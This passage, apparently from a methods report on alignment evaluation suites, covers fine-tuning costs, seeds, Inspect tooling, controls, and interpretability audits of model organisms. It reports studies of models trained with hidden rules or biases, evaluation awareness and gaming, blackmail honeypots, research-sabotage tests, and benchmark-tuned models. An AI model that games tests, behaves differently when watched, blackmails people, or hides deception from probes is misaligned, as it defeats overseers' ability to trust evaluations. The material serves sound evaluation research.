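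A LoRA adapter's content hash has to cover its settings file as well as its weights. The settings file contains a scaling factor, and halving that factor halves the adapter's effect, so two adapters with identical weight files could behave very differently.

Tinker lets researchers attach these details to a checkpoint as metadata, but overwriting the checkpoint without supplying new metadata deletes the old metadata. A training recipe could also have a comparability version, as tasks in Inspect Evals do, that increases when a change to the data or recipe could affect the trained model. Each increase would be expensive, because a researcher who wants comparable results would have to retrain the old models, not just retest them.

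### Eighteen runs for one base model

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the insecure-code experiment on a new model. The experiment has two arms. Chance affects each training run, so they use three random seeds. They don't know the right learning rate for the new model, so they try three. This makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 training runs.

If each run trains once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens, it processes 3 million tokens. At Thinking Machines' prices, the training costs are:

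| Base model | Price per million tokens | One run | 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $1.32 | $24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $6.60 | $19.80 | $356 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | $32.00 | $96.00 | $1,728 |

Asking the 18 checkpoints and the original model eight questions, 30 times each, produces 19 × 8 × 30 = 4,560 answers. If each answer is 300 tokens long, generating them with Qwen3.5-397B costs about $10, plus the cost of the grader. Most of the bill is therefore for training, which is still a small expense for a laboratory. The researcher's time probably matters more than the bill, especially if some runs fail.

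Storage limits can cause a failure that is hard to notice. Tinker's free plan allows 100 checkpoints. A researcher who saves six per run would need 108 for 18 runs. Tinker would reach the limit during the seventeenth run, save one last checkpoint and stop. That checkpoint would load and answer questions normally, even though its training was incomplete.

The researcher can save money by first training both arms at all three learning rates with one seed, which takes six runs, and then training the other two seeds only at the chosen rate, which takes four. These ten runs are enough for the main comparison. Running all 18 also tests whether the result holds at neighbouring learning rates, which seems worth a few hundred dollars if the finding is important.

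### Choosing the learning rate

If the learning rate is too low, the model barely learns to write insecure code, so the treated arm looks safe. If it's too high, training can damage the model so much that its answers stop making sense, even in the control arm.

Picking the learning rate that gives the largest difference between the arms biases the result in the same way as choosing a probe's layer on the test data. Suppose insecure code has no effect on this model, and the measured difference at each of three learning rates has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the three differences will average 3.4 points in the direction the researcher expected. Trying more learning rates on one model than on another would also make the first model look more vulnerable.

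A better criterion is how well the model learned the training task, such as its loss on code examples that weren't in the training data. The researcher can also require the model to keep most of its general ability. If the arms are meant to differ only in their data, both should use the same learning rate. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effects of the data and the learning rate.

The arms of an experiment can't share a learning rate when they use different training methods. Wang and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. In their main experiment, the learning rates for SFT were about ten times those for DPO. In another, they took 80 SFT models, each of which followed a hidden rule about which cars to buy, and retrained them with DPO. They adjusted the DPO settings until each retrained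 model followed its rule in at least 95% of held-out cases, and didn't use the later interpretability results to choose the settings. The default settings were enough for all 20 of the simplest rules but only 7 of the 20 most complex ones.

Experimental arms matched on one measure can still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues describe two models trained to give false baking advice, both of which did so 71% of the time. On an ordinary chat question, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself.

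### How the recipe affects later tests

Researchers use model organisms to judge interpretability methods. If a method fails to find the trained flaw, the method may be weak or the model may be damaged. Wang and colleagues therefore checked each organism's general knowledge, chat quality and written reasoning, and whether its activations obviously revealed the training. They then tested whether these qualities were related to what interpretability tools found.

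Zhong and colleagues originally trained the 80 car-buying models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On average, the SFT versions' chat quality scores were 86% of the base model's, and the DPO versions' were higher. Changes in these qualities accounted for an extra 25% of the variation in how much better or worse the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, worked after retraining. In one example, an auditor using the logit lens could predict 56% of the SFT version's decisions and 76% of the DPO version's, although both had learned the same rule.

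Comparing two versions of the same rule was important. When Wang and colleagues compared the original 80 models with each other, auditors did better on the more capable ones. But so did an auditor that saw only ten of the model's decisions and used no interpretability tool. The complexity of the rules explained this pattern, because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to the model during training. The relationship disappeared after Wang and colleagues accounted for complexity.

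They found that the training recipe had a similar effect in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, who had trained three harmless quirks, such as mentioning Italian food too often, into a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each in up to seven ways. There was a 96% chance that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in a random DPO model than in a random SFT model. A researcher who tried the logit lens only on the SFT models would think less of it than one who tried it on the DPO models.

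Wang and colleagues also trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each had one of three medical biases, such as favouring aggressive treatment for young patients. They ran 288 training runs, covering several recipes with three seeds for each setting. They made another 315 models without further training by merging DPO models with the base. Merging averages the two sets of weights:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

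where *W*₀ is the base model, *W*₁ is the trained one, and *q* is between 0 and 1. A model passed if it showed the bias often enough for the relevant patients and rarely enough for others. In the table, 1 means no worse than the base model.

| Recipe | Passed | Medical accuracy (age, race, gender bias) | Naturalness of reasoning (age, race, gender bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24 of 72 | 0.74, 0.89, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 |
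| SFT with chat data | 13 of 72 | 0.71, 0.86, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.79 |
| DPO | 34 of 72 | 0.88, 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 |
| DPO with chat data | 34 of 72 | 0.94, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.94 |
| DPO, merged | 58 of 315 | 0.92, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.96 |

Only 105 of the 288 training runs (36%) produced a model that passed, so anyone planning 18 runs on a new model should expect some to be unusable.

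Wang and colleagues recommend merging, using DPO rather than SFT, and leaving out general chat data unless there is a specific reason to add it. Their results give good support for choosing DPO. The case against chat data is less clear, because adding it to DPO made the models' reasoning less natural but slightly improved their medical accuracy for all three biases.

They then had an AI auditor look for the bias in all 163 models that passed. The results only weakly support their broader claim that a model's quality predicts what an audit will find. One interpretability tool detected more of the bias in race-bias models with higher medical accuracy, but less in gender-bias models with better chat quality. Of the 60 correlations between a quality measure and the auditor's score, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The recipe can clearly affect later tests, but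 researchers can't yet use these measures to predict the direction of the effect. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Results published only as figures

In the earlier paper, Szablewski and colleagues published the interpretability results for the 19 quirk models as figures without the full numbers, so Wang and colleagues had to run the audits again. They applied two tools in two ways each, which made 76 combinations of model and audit. They could check only that their results looked broadly like the published figures.

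Nobody could detect a difference of a few points between the two sets of results. The correlations with model quality also rely on the new numbers, so any mistake in repeating the audits would affect them. Saving a small file with one row per model and audit would have made the repeat unnecessary. Wang and colleagues could repeat the audits only because the trained models were public. If the models had been deleted, the researchers would have had to retrain them from the original recipes.

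### How much the seed matters

Published evidence on how seeds affect alignment fine-tuning is limited beyond Schreiber and Goldstein's results with two seeds. Although Wang and colleagues don't report results for each of their three seeds, their totals suggest that the seed matters. All six DPO settings passed in one set of runs for the gender bias, but the same settings passed in only 12 of 18 runs across three seeds. Random variation in the models' answers during testing may explain part of the difference.

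Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a Stanford experiment that trained GPT-OSS-20B to make the influences on its reasoning easier to detect. Monitoring accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 held-out examples. The second figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of examples alone. The experiment used only one seed, so it doesn't measure the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

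Three seeds per arm give only a rough estimate of the difference between arms. If a model's alignment score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of that difference is √(8²/3 + 8²/3) = 6.5 points. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors (18 points) in each direction, instead of the usual 2. The 21-point difference that Costa and Vicente found between Qwen3's two arms would only just exceed that margin. The other 12 of the 18 runs don't narrow the interval much, because they use different learning rates and aren't extra seeds.

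Testing the model after training can add its own randomness. When Wang and colleagues ran one auditing tool five times on the same car-buying model, the auditor's accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. A researcher who tested each checkpoint once could mistake a difference like that for an effect of the seed. Repeating the test on one checkpoint shows how much of the variation comes from the test, and usually takes much less compute than another training run.

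## How can a suite be rerun on a new model, and how can its failures be noticed?

A suite is a set of experiments that a laboratory runs on each new model. If researchers record which stages of an experiment depend on which others, they can repeat only the stages that a change affects. They also need a way to recognise a broken experiment, because it can finish without an error and produce the same null result as a working experiment when there is nothing to find.

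### What to repeat after a change

The deception probe has five stages:

1. Generate transcripts from the prompts.
2. Label each transcript as a lie or honest.
3. Capture activations from the transcripts.
4. Choose a layer and fit the probe.
5. Score the probe on transcripts it hasn't seen.

The insecure-code experiment has four stages: train the checkpoints, generate answers, grade them and compare the arms. When something changes, the researcher has to repeat the first stage that uses it and every later stage that depends on its results.

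| What changed | Repeat for the deception probe | Repeat for the insecure-code experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The final statistic, such as AUC | The score | The comparison |
| The grader | Labels, probe and score | Grades and comparison |
| The test prompts | Test transcripts, with their labels, activations and score | Answers, grades and comparison |
| The training recipe | Nothing | Everything |
| The base model | Everything | Everything |

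With a new grader, the researcher only has to rescore the saved answers from the fine-tuning experiment. The probe experiment takes more work because the grader's labels are also the probe's training data. The researcher has to fit a new probe, but can reuse the transcripts and activations.

Only the prompts, the training data and the code can be reused with a new base model. The lie labels on the old model's transcripts depend on what that model believed, so running those transcripts through the new model to save time would not give valid labels.

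If each stage saves content hashes of everything it used, researchers can tell which results are out of date. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), which tests AI systems that build browser games, ties every score to hashes of the prompt, the grading rubric, the game's files and the test suite. If someone edits the rubric, its hash changes and no longer matches the one saved with the old scores.

Hashes of the data also prevent unnecessary reruns. If tidying the code that builds the prompts leaves every prompt the same, the hashes will match and nothing needs to be rerun.

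### Eval sets in Inspect

Inspect can already repeat part of an experiment using an eval set, which runs several tasks on several models with one command and keeps their logs in one directory. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect retries failed tasks up to ten times by default. If the researcher enters the same command again, Inspect runs only what is missing. To test a new model, the researcher adds its name to the command, and the old models' results stay as they are.

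The tasks in an eval set are independent, so for a probe experiment the researcher could generate the transcripts with one eval set, fit the probe in a separate script, and score it with a second eval set. The scoring task should take the probe's content hash as an argument. Inspect uses a task's arguments to match it with its log, so it treats a refitted probe, which has a new hash, as new work. If the argument were a fixed name such as `probe-latest`, Inspect would probably treat the task as complete and keep the old probe's score. The hash is also a string, and UK AISI advises against passing custom Python objects as task arguments because Inspect can't save such objects consistently.

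The companion package Inspect Flow runs every combination of the chosen tasks, models and settings. It can also tag and check logs after a run, and that step would be a convenient time to record whether an experiment was valid.

### Errors that change the score

By default, a single failed sample stops an Inspect task. Researchers can allow some failures, for example in up to 10% of samples, and Inspect then leaves those samples out of the score. This can bias the score if the failures aren't random, and in an activation experiment they often won't be. Long transcripts are the most likely to exhaust GPU memory, so the probe could end up being scored mostly on short ones.

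Retrying crashed samples can also bias a score, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts, fails in 30%, and crashes in the other 30%, always when it was about to fail. If Inspect repeats each crashed attempt until it finishes, the success rate rises from 40% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 57%. UK AISI recommends checking whether the results of retried samples differ from the rest.

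Blocked replies are a particular problem for alignment tests because they can make a model appear well behaved. When a company's content filter stops a reply, Inspect by default scores whatever the agent had already produced, and a scorer that looks for harmful behaviour will probably find none. The `--fail-on-refusal` option counts these cases as errors instead, but a refusal that the model writes itself still counts as an ordinary answer.

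A log with the status "success" can still be missing data. After a crash, the researcher can tell Inspect to abandon the samples that were still running, and Inspect may then mark the log as successful. If the crash came during an outage at the model's provider, that could be most of the samples. The `--incomplete-max` option limits how many samples Inspect may abandon. Printing the number of scored samples next to every score would also make missing samples easier to notice.

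### Why finding nothing is ambiguous

An experiment may find nothing because the model lacks the property or because the experiment failed to detect it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) tested whether models sabotage research tasks and confirmed no cases, but two of the models often refused the tasks. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those samples are closer to missing data than to evidence of good behaviour.

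Finding nothing is weaker evidence when the experiment might be broken. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has some property. A working experiment would detect the property 80% of the time and never give a false alarm, but there is a 30% chance that the experiment is broken and will find nothing in any model. If the model has the property, the chance of finding nothing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it doesn't, the chance is 1. After the experiment finds nothing, the probability that the model has the property is therefore 0.44 / (0.44 + 1) = 31%. If the researcher knew that the experiment was working, the probability would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 17%.

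The easiest way to check for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in frontier models, but treats the figure as a lower bound on evaluation awareness because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

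The prompt can also determine the result. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no written evaluation awareness in most of the open models it covers. Removing instructions that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Two laboratories could therefore get different results for the same model because their system prompts differ by a few words.

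A low score may also reflect weak abilities. In a test by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the scenario and adjusted its answers in 60% of cases, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

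### A dry run and a familiar model

The quickest check is to run the whole experiment on a few samples. lm-evaluation-harness has a `--limit` option for this, and the quick start in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* uses `--max-eval-instances 10`. For Inspect Evals, UK AISI has coding agents check new tasks against a list, starting by running two samples on a small model.

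A dry run finds missing packages, wrong names and empty fields, but its score is almost meaningless. Its samples must include both lies and honest transcripts for the software to compute an AUC, so taking the first ten transcripts won't work if the dataset lists all the lies first.

For the deception probe, the researcher should print the token at the position the probe reads. This takes a minute and would reveal that the probe is reading a chat marker instead of the end of an answer. In a dry run of the fine-tuning experiment, the researcher could train for ten steps, save the adapter, load it in the harness, and confirm that the next-token probabilities differ from the base model's.

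The next check is to repeat the full experiment on an older model whose result is known. If the new result matches, the data, the scorer and the current software versions are probably fine. If it doesn't, there is no point in testing the new model yet. The researcher should compare individual answers as well as totals, as Batzner and colleagues did with HELM's results.

This check can't find faults specific to the new model, such as an unfamiliar chat template or a different layer structure.

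### Planting the behaviour

A positive control is a run whose correct result is known in advance, and it should use the new model. For the deception probe, a simple control is to instruct the model to lie about easy facts and check whether the probe detects the lies. If it doesn't, an even simpler control is to fit a probe that distinguishes French prompts from English ones. Almost any language model should represent that difference, so a failure there points to the wrong layer, the wrong token or damaged activations.

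A more demanding control is to train the model to have the behaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The training began with documents describing the model as doing this, to imitate how such a habit might develop naturally. Because type hints can be counted, it was easy to check whether a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed.

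*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also uses a planted marker. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that denied the scenario was an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. A sentence describing the scenario as deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. Steering vectors worked less well than prompts. A researcher who tried only the deployment sentence on an unfamiliar model might wrongly conclude that its behaviour had little to do with evaluation awareness.

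Passing a positive control shows that an experiment can detect the right kind of behaviour. The experiment could still miss subtler versions, because planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

The fine-tuning experiment needs a positive control for its grader. The researcher can write 20 plainly harmful answers and 20 harmless ones, mix them with the real answers, and check that the grader separates them. This takes very little work and would catch a grader that refuses to grade harmful text or gives every answer a score of 90.

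### Controls that should do nothing

A negative control is a run that should show no effect. In the fine-tuning experiment, this is the arm trained on secure code. In a steering experiment, it can use matched random vectors. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B along a direction between evaluation and deployment, which changed the model's behaviour on three separate tasks. Matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects. The steering lowered accuracy on general tests only modestly, so damage to the model probably doesn't explain the results.

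A control that is neutral on one model may not be neutral on another. A team at the UK AI Security Institute steered GLM-5 in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. One control vector came from the difference between two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one designed to suppress evaluation awareness. The model usually committed blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often remarked on being tested.

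The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A random direction may have little to do with anything the model represents, while the difference between two real sentences is likely to involve something the model uses. An experiment should therefore include several controls of each kind. A targeted vector with no special effect would have a larger effect than a single comparable control half the time, but it would have a larger effect than all of 19 such controls only 1 time in 20.

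### Checking that the training worked

A training experiment also needs a test of the behaviour it trained directly. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the researcher should give both arms new programming tasks and count how many solutions contain security holes. If the treated arm writes insecure code on 60% of tasks and the control arm on 5%, the training worked. If the figures are 6% and 5%, the researcher can't conclude anything about emergent misalignment from equal alignment scores, because the treated model never learned to write insecure code.

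This failure is common enough to plan for, as Wang and colleagues' medical-bias models showed.

### Four outcomes

A plain score has no way to show that an experiment was broken or couldn't run. A suite could instead report one of four outcomes for each experiment on each model:

| Outcome | Deception probe | Insecure-code experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The probe separates new lies from honest answers, and the controls pass | The treated arm is clearly less aligned than the control arm, and the training worked |
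| Not found | The probe is near chance, although it detects lies in the positive control | The arms don't clearly differ, although the treated arm learned to write insecure code |
| Invalid | The probe fails the positive control, or scores well with shuffled labels | The treated arm still writes secure code, or its answers no longer make sense |
| Unsupported | Only an API is available, so nobody outside the company can read activations | Nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model |

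The researcher should first check whether the backend supports the experiment, then whether the checks passed, and only then look at the main result. People tend to search for bugs when a result disappoints them and stop when it looks right. Choosing the checks in advance means that a result the researcher hoped for has to pass them too.

A report of "not found" should also state how large an effect the experiment could have missed. With three seeds per arm and the variation assumed in the earlier example, the fine-tuning experiment can miss a difference of nearly 18 points. If the probe's test set has 100 lies and 100 honest transcripts, a useless probe's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result of 0.55 could mean no signal or a weak one.

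The outcome applies only to the kind of behaviour that the experiment tested. A probe might detect instructed lies but perform at chance on a model organism that conceals a goal. The suite should then report "found" for instructed lies and "not found" for concealed goals, rather than averaging them.

Invalid runs should stay on record. In *Game-Creation-Agents*, a parsing fault in the evaluator invalidated six attempts at a Solitaire task. New runs replaced them, but the old ones are still listed as exclusions, separate from the 120 runs that count. If researchers deleted such runs, nobody could check whether the reason was a fault or the result.

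An experiment that a model doesn't support should leave a blank in the results table. Entering zero would make a closed model look as if it had passed a deception test that nobody ran.

### Why small models aren't enough

Small models are good for finding bugs, but some behaviours may not exist in them. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested open models on honeypots, scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, showed signs of evaluation gaming, meaning that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, showed evaluation awareness. They found neither in smaller models.

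These results also show awareness without gaming. In the blackmail scenario, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test in roughly a quarter of runs, but it was about as likely to commit blackmail in those runs as in the others. A suite that measured only such remarks would have missed this difference between the two large models. Two large models are too few to show that size causes either behaviour, since their training also differs from that of the smaller models.

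If a laboratory had developed its suite on an 8-billion-parameter model, "not found" would have been the correct result for that model but a poor prediction for GLM-5. The laboratory would also never have seen its experiment detect natural evaluation gaming. Researchers can partly solve this by planting the behaviour in the small model and confirming that the code detects it before they pay for a run on the large one.

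Large models also run on different code, because they need several machines and researchers often round their weights to save memory. vLLM-Lens ran GLM-5 in 8-bit precision. It couldn't benchmark nnsight's vLLM version across several machines, because that version ran out of memory with more than about 100 samples, even on small models. Researchers therefore have to repeat the dry run and the positive control on the full-size model.

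### Tuning models to the suite

If a suite stays the same for years, developers can tune their models to it, as some did with the format of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, subtle tuning to benchmarks is standard practice at many laboratories, and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind.

The biology software company LatchBio suspects that Kimi K3 was trained on tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model's published coding scores rival those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos, but that it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's own biology tests. Kimi K3's reasoning also kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. The gap in scores is weak evidence by itself, because a model can be better at coding than at biology. The references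 to a grader are harder to explain without training on tests.

The danger is greater for alignment experiments. If a developer trains a model until a published deception probe no longer detects deception, the model may be more honest, or its lies may be harder to detect. Refitting the probe on the finished model helps because the new probe can find a direction that the old one missed, but it may also miss deception.

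The best protection is to publish the procedure and keep some of the scenarios private. A laboratory can also write new scenarios for each new model and run them on an older model too, so that the two models' results remain comparable.

### Old defaults

A shared suite can also repeat one mistake on every model. For example, Inspect lets a model grade its own answers by default, and researchers might copy the layer number in vLLM-Lens's sample scorer without checking it. Once many published results depend on a default, changing it makes them harder to compare with new results, so maintainers have a reason to keep it.

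Separate scripts for each model also contain mistakes, which have to be corrected script by script. A reasonable compromise is to keep the defaults for the main comparison and change one of them in a small extra run on each new model. For example, a laboratory could find out with a few hundred grading calls that changing the grader reverses the result.

### The cost of upkeep

HELM suggests that a large suite is hard to keep running. Stanford intended to update it continuously, according to systems-analysis.ru. Since 1 June 2026, volunteers have maintained it as their time allows, and they add no new features. HELM's policy gives no reason for this change, though it cites a lack of bandwidth as the reason the maintainers no longer support research collaborations.

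According to HELM's policy, the core software will probably work for a long time, but many tests and models depend on outside APIs that can change, and companies withdraw models. The policy therefore advises users to check that a test still works before relying on it.

HELM's volunteers still accept widely used models and tests, but not "low-effort finetunes" or "homebrew" scenarios. That would probably exclude an insecure-code checkpoint and a laboratory's own deception test. The licence allows the laboratory to keep its own modified copy of HELM, but its staff would have to do the repairs.

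An alignment suite can avoid some of these problems. It can be much smaller than HELM, and experiments on downloaded weights don't break when a company changes its API. Coding agents can do some of the routine work, as they do in checking new tasks for Inspect Evals. UK AISI tells those agents to note their uncertainty and leave an item unchecked when their confidence is low, which is a sensible rule for repairs too.

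Inspect also lets developers mark inexpensive tasks as "light" and run only those. A laboratory could run its light tasks every month on one familiar open model, with the positive controls included. If an update breaks something, researchers then have time to fix it before they need the suite for a new model.
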